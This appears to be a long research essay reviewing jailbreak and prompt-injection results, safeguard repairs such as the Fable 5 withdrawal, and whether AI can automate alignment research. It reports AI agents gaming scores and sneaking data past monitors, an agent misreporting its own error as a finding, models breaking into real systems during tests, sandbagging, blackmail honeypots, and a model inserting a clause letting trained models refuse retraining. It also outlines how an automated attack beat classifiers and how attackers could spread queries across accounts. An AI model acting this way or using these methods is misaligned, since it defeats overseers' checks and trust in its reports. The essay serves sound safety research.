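Companies may also have better automated defense research than they publish. OpenAI trained its attacker at the scale of a production model before announcing it, and *GPT-Red* describes plans for a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker. Criminals don't publish their tools either, so it is hard to say which side's unpublished work is more advanced.

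Lack of interest in defense seems less important. Claudini appeared in March 2026 and AutoRISE in April, while the four defense systems date from August to November. With so few papers, the order could be chance, but a delay of about five months looks more like researchers starting late on defense than neglecting it.

Claudini argues that every new defense should survive attacks from an autoresearch loop before anyone believes its results. The paper's attack method needs access to a model's weights. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on small open models, whose weights are available, so someone could run that test on their results now.

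## Observations of deployed systems

Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how hard a deployed product is to misuse. Researchers test a published defense that stays the same while they attack it, whereas a company can put several defenses around a product, change them overnight and ban customers who keep setting them off. The main public record of outside testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 advanced models since November 2023.

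### A jailbreak in every system tested

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. Models jailbroken this way answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. The institute has kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, including in GPT-5.6 before its release. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception, since Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it at the end of June 2026, but by then the public had had access to the model for less than four days.

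The 40-fold rise in expert time comes from two models, released six months apart, that AISI tested on biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes because a publicly known technique still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The figure therefore compares applying a known attack with inventing one. If nobody had published the first technique, the first model might have taken much longer to jailbreak, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking known attacks. Blocking them still helps a lot against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and AISI expects that a novice would need far more than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

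AISI doesn't name the two models. It credits the progress to extra safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster discovery and patching of universal jailbreaks. Progress was much more limited for some companies' models and for most kinds of non-biological misuse. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

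More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had earlier found that more capable targets were harder for a given attacker model to break, but the competition's attacks came from people, and the models also differed in how much work their developers had put into safeguards. AISI thinks this safeguard work matters most, in which case robustness would depend largely on how much of it a company chooses to do.

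### An automated attack on two companies' classifiers

In February 2026, AISI announced a program that finds universal jailbreaks automatically. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the program succeeded against two of the best-defended systems in public use, Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the program needs is whether the system blocked an input. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers, and the first to beat OpenAI's without starting from attacks written by people. Both companies said they knew of no earlier attack that had done this.

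To measure success, the testers used questions about biological misuse that were new to the program and scored each answer on whether it contained specific technical details. Without the attack, the scores were zero.

| System | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score | Best of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with basic prompting to get fuller answers | same attack | same attack | 68% | 80.4% |
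| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues explain in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that the averages for Anthropic's system leave out empty responses, so a single query would do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

These costs are tiny compared with the roughly 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's public challenge in 2025. But the $330 covers only the queries for the final attack, not the months AISI spent developing the method. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for safety researchers, three months of one researcher's time would cost about $78,000, more than 200 times as much as the queries. AISI has withheld some details to make the attack harder to copy, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Once someone has a working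 version, though, attacking another system may cost little more than the queries.

The program gets past the classifier, but the model behind it may still refuse, so the testers also added a simple jailbreak that people had already found. AISI considers this part much easier than beating the classifier. As with GCG, the program carried out a method that people had invented.

The most important difference from a real attack is that the companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. The attack sets off the classifier many times while the program is learning. If half of the 660,000 queries did so and a company closed each account after 1,000 blocked inputs, the attacker would go through 330 accounts, or 3,300 if the limit were 100. Opening that many accounts without attracting attention could easily be harder than paying for the queries.

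AISI therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect that an input is the latest of 100,000 similar attempts. Improving the classifier may slow the attack, but AISI doubts that would be enough, since the attack program can start learning again from the improved version's decisions. But batch-level monitoring has to work while the attacker is still searching. The finished jailbreak works on new questions, so its user needs only a few queries, and anyone who receives a copy can skip the search.

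Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both reproduced it with AISI and have developed defenses against it. The tests were run in November 2025, so they don't measure how well either company's current safeguards would do. They are strong evidence that a system can withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and still be vulnerable to an automated search, at least if nobody interrupts the search.

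### Success rates in company system cards

Companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards contain the most useful series of results on automated attacks, though it covers prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The attacks are generated by Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

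The table comes from the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. It lists the models in order of release. All of them reasoned before acting, and none had extra safeguards. "Computer use" means the model operates a computer through its screen.

| Model | Coding, attempts that succeeded | Coding, scenarios broken | Computer use, attempts that succeeded | Computer use, scenarios broken |
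|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 36 of 40 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0 of 40 | 0.43% | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |

The results improved a great deal overall, but not steadily. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on both tests, and Anthropic said it was investigating the decline in coding. Opus 5, which followed in July, was close to Mythos 5 in the coding test. The attacker in that test had trained against Sonnet 4.6 but not against the newest models, which makes Sonnet 4.6 look worse than it was and gave the newest models an advantage.

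Earlier results don't belong in this table because the attacker may have been different. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, whose card appeared in February 2026, resisted every coding attack in 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios. It could have been less robust, but a stronger attacker seems a likelier explanation. For computer use, VentureBeat reported that the chance of at least one successful attack on Opus 4.6 was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. The two figures for 200 attempts match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so the scenarios may be the same ones as in the table.

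In Anthropic's browser test, professional human red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each model faced them in 129 simulated environments. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and 6.5% with the safeguards then in use. The same safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic built new safeguards in response to the failures in this test, and with those the attacks on Mythos 5 failed in all 129 environments. Defenses outside the model made more difference in this test than the choice between the two models. But Anthropic doesn't report letting the red-teamers adapt their attacks to the new safeguards, so the final result is static. The re-tests of academic defenses give good reason to distrust static results.

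A third test replays attacks that people wrote for a public competition. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed was 9.6% for Opus 4.8, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 4.8% for Mythos 5. The chance for a single attempt was 0.1% for all three, so that measure can no longer be used to distinguish them. Anthropic says its models have scored near the maximum for several releases and that it has not found a good replacement for the test that works across companies.

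The series changed again with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. When a safeguard blocks a request to that model, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and Anthropic now includes this switch in its prompt-injection tests. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in those tests was on the older model. The new results are more realistic for customers, but they can't extend the table because they measure two models together. They also show that a safeguard against misuse can make hijacking easier by passing the conversation to a more vulnerable model.

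No comparable series of figures exists across companies. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from its own attacker, GPT-Red, and the safety overview it published with GPT-6 Astra gives no success rates. Anthropic warns that even its own adaptive tests are not directly comparable between providers. It also says the tests deliberately favor the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and doesn't have to avoid detection. A real attacker's success rate per attempt would probably be lower.

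Outsiders can also run large automated tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from a lab at the Italian institute AI4I, reports hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that the remaining weaknesses were larger than overall averages suggest.

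### Models that anyone can download

A company can monitor use, ban users and fix flaws later only while it controls access to the model. Anyone who has the weights can switch off any separate classifier and cheaply train away the model's refusals.

*Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, also worked on the new model without any changes. People with little skill can reuse the same text on many requests. Attackers didn't need automation in this case because they could copy one person's work.

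Some open models attempt risky tasks even without a jailbreak. The nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that in tests by the British and American governments, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

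Results for prompt injection are better. In CAISI's tests, publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and it seemed to withstand more rounds of adaptive red-teaming than other open models, though fewer than closed American ones. The same model can therefore be fairly hard to hijack and still help with almost anything its user asks. People who run agents want them to resist injections and have no reason to remove that protection, whereas someone who wants help with a cyberattack does have a reason to remove the model's refusals.

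These open models are also close behind the leading closed ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before others get similar abilities without safeguards. A stronger classifier on a closed model can protect that time but can't extend it much. If the gap is five months, a safeguard that holds for two years is still useful for newly developed abilities, but after five months it does little to keep people from the abilities the model had at release, because open models have them too.

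Developers can try to build protection into a model's weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that users might undo the protection by training the models further.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a deployed safeguard began in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they intervened in under 5% of sessions.

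Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

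The bypass seems to have been modest. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

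Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders ordinarily ask, and that the model had worked as intended. The government's response, she said, "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem, and told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had promptly fixed it or paused access. Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute, because the Amazon document isn't public and much of Axios' account comes from unnamed people on the two sides. But if much weaker models could do the same things, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have.

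Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure covers only the technique as Amazon reported it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the controls began. CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

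The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The cyber safeguards still had a visible effect in September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo notes that the safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Why a three-hour job took 19 days

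Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready, but if training and evaluation took less than three hours, as they had in 2025, machine work accounted for less than 1% of the 19 days. Much of the time went into reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and people also had to agree on what the model should refuse to do. Faster training would hardly have shortened either task.

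The episode is poor evidence about automated attacks, since nothing in the public accounts suggests that Amazon used one, but it is better evidence about how much human work defense requires. Anthropic's safeguards were among the most automated in use, yet the company needed twice as many people to prepare them for launch. Its new commitments also require people, since they include a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a program for outside researchers to submit them.

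Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. If the first score is zero, the others don't count. Judging by Anthropic's account of them, the Amazon findings would probably score zero or close to it.

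The first criterion makes severity depend on what other tools can do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been dangerous before then, but it adds nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A classifier therefore needs updating as other tools improve, even if nobody invents a new jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates most findings as minor, but a simple count of successful jailbreaks would be worse because it would treat the Amazon bypass the same as one that gave any user expert help with an attack.

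Cybersecurity is especially hard to police this way because a company testing its own network needs the same help as an intruder. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and whether they have permission, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text. It therefore blocked many legitimate security tasks on Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusted. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described an expanded version of this restricted access. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organizations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Checking applicants takes more human work than running a classifier, but it gives the company information that training on conversations can't supply.

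### Attacks that nobody reports

Companies see only the attacks that their systems catch. Suppose a company detects 100 of the 200 jailbreak attempts made each week, and the number it detects then falls to 20. Its safeguards may have discouraged attackers, who now make 40 attempts a week, half of which the company detects. Or attackers may still make 200 attempts, of which the company now detects only 10%. The company would see the same number in both cases, and someone who has found a jailbreak that helps them build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack has no reason to report it.

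Red-teaming avoids this problem because testers know the outcomes of their own attacks. AISI's record is convincing evidence that skilled people could break the systems it tested, and its timings give a rough idea of the effort required. Neither measures how often criminals succeed. AISI's experts know more than most attackers, and they don't have to avoid bans because their accounts are exempt. But a well-funded group could have more people and time than AISI, so AISI's timings aren't an upper limit on what attackers can do.

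Secrecy also makes the defenders' side hard to judge. Companies keep their monitoring rules secret because publishing them would help attackers avoid them, so outsiders can't calculate how many accounts an attack like AISI's would use up. Companies also decide which tests to publish. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was easier to hijack than its predecessor, which makes its figures more credible, but it chose the tests and could replace them when it wanted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacts. AISI doesn't name the models in its 40-fold comparison, so outsiders can't check whether they came from the same company or had similar safeguards.

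## From jailbreaks to AI-automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody has tested. Some AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research. The results on jailbreaks suggest that the benefits could be uneven, for reasons that fit into four premises:

1. Automation speeds up research most where success is cheap to check.
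2. It is cheap to check that someone has found a failure in a model.
3. It is expensive to check that a fix will hold in new situations.
4. Much of alignment research needs fixes that hold in new situations.

If all four are true, AI systems will speed up finding alignment failures much more than fixing them. They may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, since a program can score most tests of coding or mathematics. Carlsmith fears this outcome, in which the loop that builds stronger systems outpaces the loop that makes them safe.

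### Alignment tasks by success signal

Real alignment work doesn't divide neatly into finding and fixing. The table starts with the tasks whose success is easiest to measure.

| Task | Success signal | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about a simplified AI system | A program accepts the proof | The theorem may not describe the real system |
| Finding misbehavior | A transcript shows the model doing it | The act may have an innocent explanation |
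| Reducing a known failure | Scores on benchmarks improve | The model may improve only on similar tests |
| Explaining why a model misbehaved | The explanation predicts new results | Other explanations may predict the same results |
| Showing that a training method holds in new situations | The model does well on tests unlike its training | The next situation may be different again |
| Judging whether a more capable model is safe to release | Experts agree that it is | The experts may share a mistake |

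Jailbreak research mostly consists of finding misbehavior and reducing known failures. If a company handed alignment research to AI systems, it would depend most on the tasks lower in the table.

### Research with a clear score

Mathematics has a nearly perfect success signal. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any invalid step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). People don't have to read the proof and only need to confirm that the statement Lean checked really is the Riemann hypothesis.

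Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to find an alignment problem with a similarly clear score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

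Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% on a test and the strong student could reach 80% with perfect teaching. If the student reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their results and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The two researchers' time would have cost about the same, $16,800, if they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers.

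The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't seen. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one method there, with simple scoring, so the result is weak evidence that the approach can't work at scale. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

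Some agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the student give that answer. Another was supposed to get the student to judge whether code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified both.

These results support the claim that automation helps most where success is easy to check, although a clear score isn't always enough. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had a clear score too, but often couldn't get old code to run. The evidence also has a selection bias, because Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that suited automation, and researchers seldom run experiments on tasks they can't score.

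The research group Epoch AI has tried to fill that gap by having people grade how well AI systems do its own work, such as planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its employees. They did better on well-defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher who knew the field would probably have caught the mistake, but no automatic score would have.

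Epoch repeated the exercise a month later with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems review each other's research. However, the top average had risen to 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, weak judgment may not hold agents back for long.

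### Confirming that a model has misbehaved

A failure that leaves a visible result is easy to confirm, even without a theory of alignment. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet.

Explaining the incidents took longer, and Anthropic was still analyzing them a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer needs an explanation like this to choose a fix, but it is much harder to check than the break-in.

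Some failures leave no visible result, such as when a model sandbags, or deliberately does worse than it could. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* summarizes tests of sabotage in automated AI research, in which monitors could detect sabotaged code but sandbagging remained hard to detect. A reviewer can find sabotage in the code itself, while a sandbagged experiment may look like an ordinary failure. The claim that failures are easy to check therefore holds much better for harmful actions than for hidden motives or withheld effort.

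### Training on the test and teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that fixes are hard to check. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical to reach its goal. In one, the model can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation. They then tried versions in which the assistant also explains its ethical reasoning, and finally ordinary conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots.

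| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The methods in the last two rows look equally good, although one used 28 times as much data. In a separate audit covering a wider range of situations, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

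An agent that saw only the honeypot score would have had no reason to prefer the advice, except to save data. It could even have made matters worse by training on the test, which, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, removes a way of detecting misalignment without removing much of the misalignment. The researchers could add the audit to the agent's score, but the agent would then optimize for the audit too, so they would need another test to check whether the fix was general.

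Small choices also had large effects. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should act. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude did most of the writing, but people worked out that the reasons mattered more than the actions.

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer who examined only the alignment training could not have predicted the difference.

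Findings about how training generalizes may not hold from one model to another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI, and found that text about misaligned AI made the models less aligned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the same documents affected its model in tests close to their content, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about aligned or misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. Both results may be right for the models involved, which makes such research hard to check.

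Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Fixes that did carry over

The best counterevidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents' top method improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of bad behavior they studied. The agents also did not need experienced people to suggest where to start. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own idea as in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea.

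Variety in the tests seems to have been essential. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize, but it did when they used three to five benchmarks with different kinds of questions. Checking a fix therefore seems to take less effort than the argument assumes, because a developer can easily add benchmarks and run them automatically.

But it is unclear how far these fixes generalize. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that most held-out tests differ only slightly from the training data. It compares them to testing a fork-recognition network on a new fork of similar design. A wooden fork with two tines would be a harder test, and a chatbot would have to generalize even further to run the world safely. Some of Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks closely resembled the ones the agents optimized. The one for power-seeking, for example, used new games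 from the same collection. The hidden jailbreak benchmark was a better test because it used unfamiliar attacks.

The automatic check for side effects was also weak. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check passed all ten because, with 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. More prompts would let it detect smaller drops, but the agents would still face no penalty for degrading abilities that nobody measured.

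In their most ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of only about 2,400 examples that raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65%, so it can't show how well the fix would hold elsewhere. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

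### How much alignment research is hard to check

Nobody has measured what share of alignment research lacks a good success signal, and researchers disagree about which problems are central. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Even if the AIs doing the research don't sabotage it, the paper argues, their results could contain systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A company that wrongly believes it has aligned its next model will release it, when it could have delayed the release had it known.

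The failures that are easiest to measure today may also not represent the failures of future models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was very worried about future ones. Chen and colleagues write that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas their own agents could train and test a model in about half an hour. They expect alignment progress to continue but worry that it will be slower than progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

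The size of that difference depends on how much of the work is evaluation. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do everything except the evaluation 20 times as fast. If evaluation takes 10 hours, the project shrinks to 14.5 hours, nearly a sevenfold speedup. If evaluation takes 80 hours, the same agents only shorten the project to 81 hours.

A developer can try to offset this by limiting how much its models can help with capabilities research. Anthropic announced that it had limited Fable 5.2's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. For example, the model is only about as good as the older Opus 5.5 at improving language-model architectures. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that such limits may serve both safety and Anthropic's competitive interests.

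### Three replies

One reply is that finding failures is a large part of safety work, so automating it would be valuable even if nothing else changed. Developers can use the failures to decide when to delay a release, and other researchers can study them. Researchers are also moving toward problems where progress is easier to measure. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to measurable tasks connected to safety. Its example is Anthropic's work on Claude's ability to recognize tests, where a simple change to the model's internal activations worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift toward monitoring models and investigating incidents. The share of alignment research that is hard to check can therefore shrink, though a measurable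 task is useful only while success at it still reflects the original goal.

OpenAI plans a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker. If this safety flywheel works, automating the discovery of failures also automates much of their repair. GPT-Red's results on prompt injection show that it can work for failures with a clear success signal. Honeypots are a harder case. An automated search could have found thousands of scenarios in which Claude misbehaved, but training on scenarios of that kind did not carry over to the audit. For the flywheel to work, fixing one failure must also prevent related ones, or someone must be able to work out what the failures have in common.

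Carlsmith gives the most developed reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes empirical research, which learns from experiments, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. He expects empirical work to be easier to evaluate and therefore easier to automate. He argues that progress in empirical work would then help people trust AI systems with conceptual work. Anthropic has a similar hope for its weak-to-strong experiment. If agents found a much better way for weak supervisors to teach strong models, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. On this view, the order in which companies automate tasks matters a great deal, because early tasks can produce better ways to check later ones.

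Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) also identifies a limit to what experiments can settle. It calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI system could succeed in acting against human control. Developers can't safely test a model in that situation. They can make sure it follows instructions where going rogue would fail, but then they have to argue that the good behavior will carry over to dangerous inputs. Even if AI systems ran a vast number of the safe experiments, developers would still need that argument.

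### When nobody is attacking

Many alignment failures are easier for developers to handle than jailbreaks. A jailbreaker searches for an input that works, while most people who use a coding agent aren't trying to make it misbehave. An attacker who can make a few hundred attempts will usually get past a defense that fails 1% of the time. But cutting an agent's rate of misbehavior in ordinary use from 22% to 1% would prevent about 95% of incidents. A fix that wouldn't stop an attacker can therefore still be very useful, as long as no single failure would be catastrophic.

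No outsider is adapting to the developer's fixes, either, so the poor record of defenses against adaptive attacks is too pessimistic a guide to failures of this kind.

### When the model is the adversary

A misaligned model could be a harder opponent than a jailbreaker, because it might behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes it is in real use and never when it thinks someone is testing it. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.1%, a hundredth of the real rate. Running more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Jailbreak defenses don't usually have this problem, because a classifier should work the same way in tests as in real use.

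Reading a model's written reasoning can catch such behavior, but this method may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Inspecting activations could help, and AI systems may speed up that research too. But researchers need examples of hidden misbehavior to test their methods, and those are hard to collect from a model that hides it well.

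The risk is greater if the same model is doing the alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, yet in ten of the 39 cheating attempts, an agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts ranked among the top three methods for its problem. In case studies Anthropic has published of leading models from several developers, some models sabotaged code and some falsified labels used to monitor other AI systems.

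Even with a full record of the work, people may not be able to tell whether a model has undermined it. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing the model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes. When he asked why it had included the clause, Claude said it had added the clause itself and had probably copied a common idea.

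This is one person's anecdote, and Breunig gives reasons to be careful with such stories. A model that takes unwanted initiative can look like a saboteur, and its later apology or explanation isn't evidence of why it acted. The developer may also have weakened the model on purpose. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards designed to make it less effective at helping with AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped that policy after criticism from researchers. While it applied, a researcher whose experiment failed might not have been able to tell from the faulty code whether the model had made a mistake, sabotaged the work or been secretly restricted by the company.
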